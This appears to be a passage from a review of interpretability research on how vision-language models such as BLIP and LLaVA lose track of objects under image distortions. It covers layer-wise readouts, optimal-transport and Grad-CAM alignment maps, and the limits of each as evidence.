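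The researchers also translated the vectors at each layer into the answer the model seemed to favour at that point. On COCO, the middle layers often still favoured "yes" under heavy noise, and the shift to "no" came near the final layers. Predictions in the middle layers fluctuated widely even on clean images, so this is only a hint that the final layers discard usable evidence. Comparing the probabilities for present and absent objects at each noise level would separate a bias towards one answer from a real loss of the ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

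### Attention and alignment maps

Qiu and colleagues had earlier looked inside models less directly, by mapping words to parts of a picture. One type of map uses optimal transport, which matches word vectors to patch vectors so that the total distance between them is smallest. The maps linked words to the right patches when pictures were clean or had brightness changes or glass blur, but often failed to do so under pixelation and zoom blur.

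The other type, Grad-CAM, highlights the parts of BLIP's attention that most influence its output for a given word. In the example given, BLIP no longer located the table or the glasses after pixelation or zoom blur, but still located objects reasonably well after a brightness change.

These maps are weaker evidence than the probes or the restored states. Qiu and colleagues present them as "qualitative evidence" on a few examples, chosen from distortions already known to do much or little harm. They do not report how often the maps are right across a dataset. A scattered map also cannot show whether the encoder lost the object or a later layer failed to connect it with the word.

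A map that highlights the right part of an image also does not show that the model relied on that part. *Where To Look?* (2026) compared how strongly a model's internal states affected its output with how well they lined up with the relevant part of the image. Under blur, the two were nearly uncorrelated in DeepSeek-VL, Qwen2.5, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.05. The study did not test Qiu and colleagues' maps, but its results are a reason to check whether those maps predict individual errors. That would require scoring the maps against hand-drawn object boxes on many images, then comparing the scores for images the model still gets right after distortion with the scores for those it now gets wrong.
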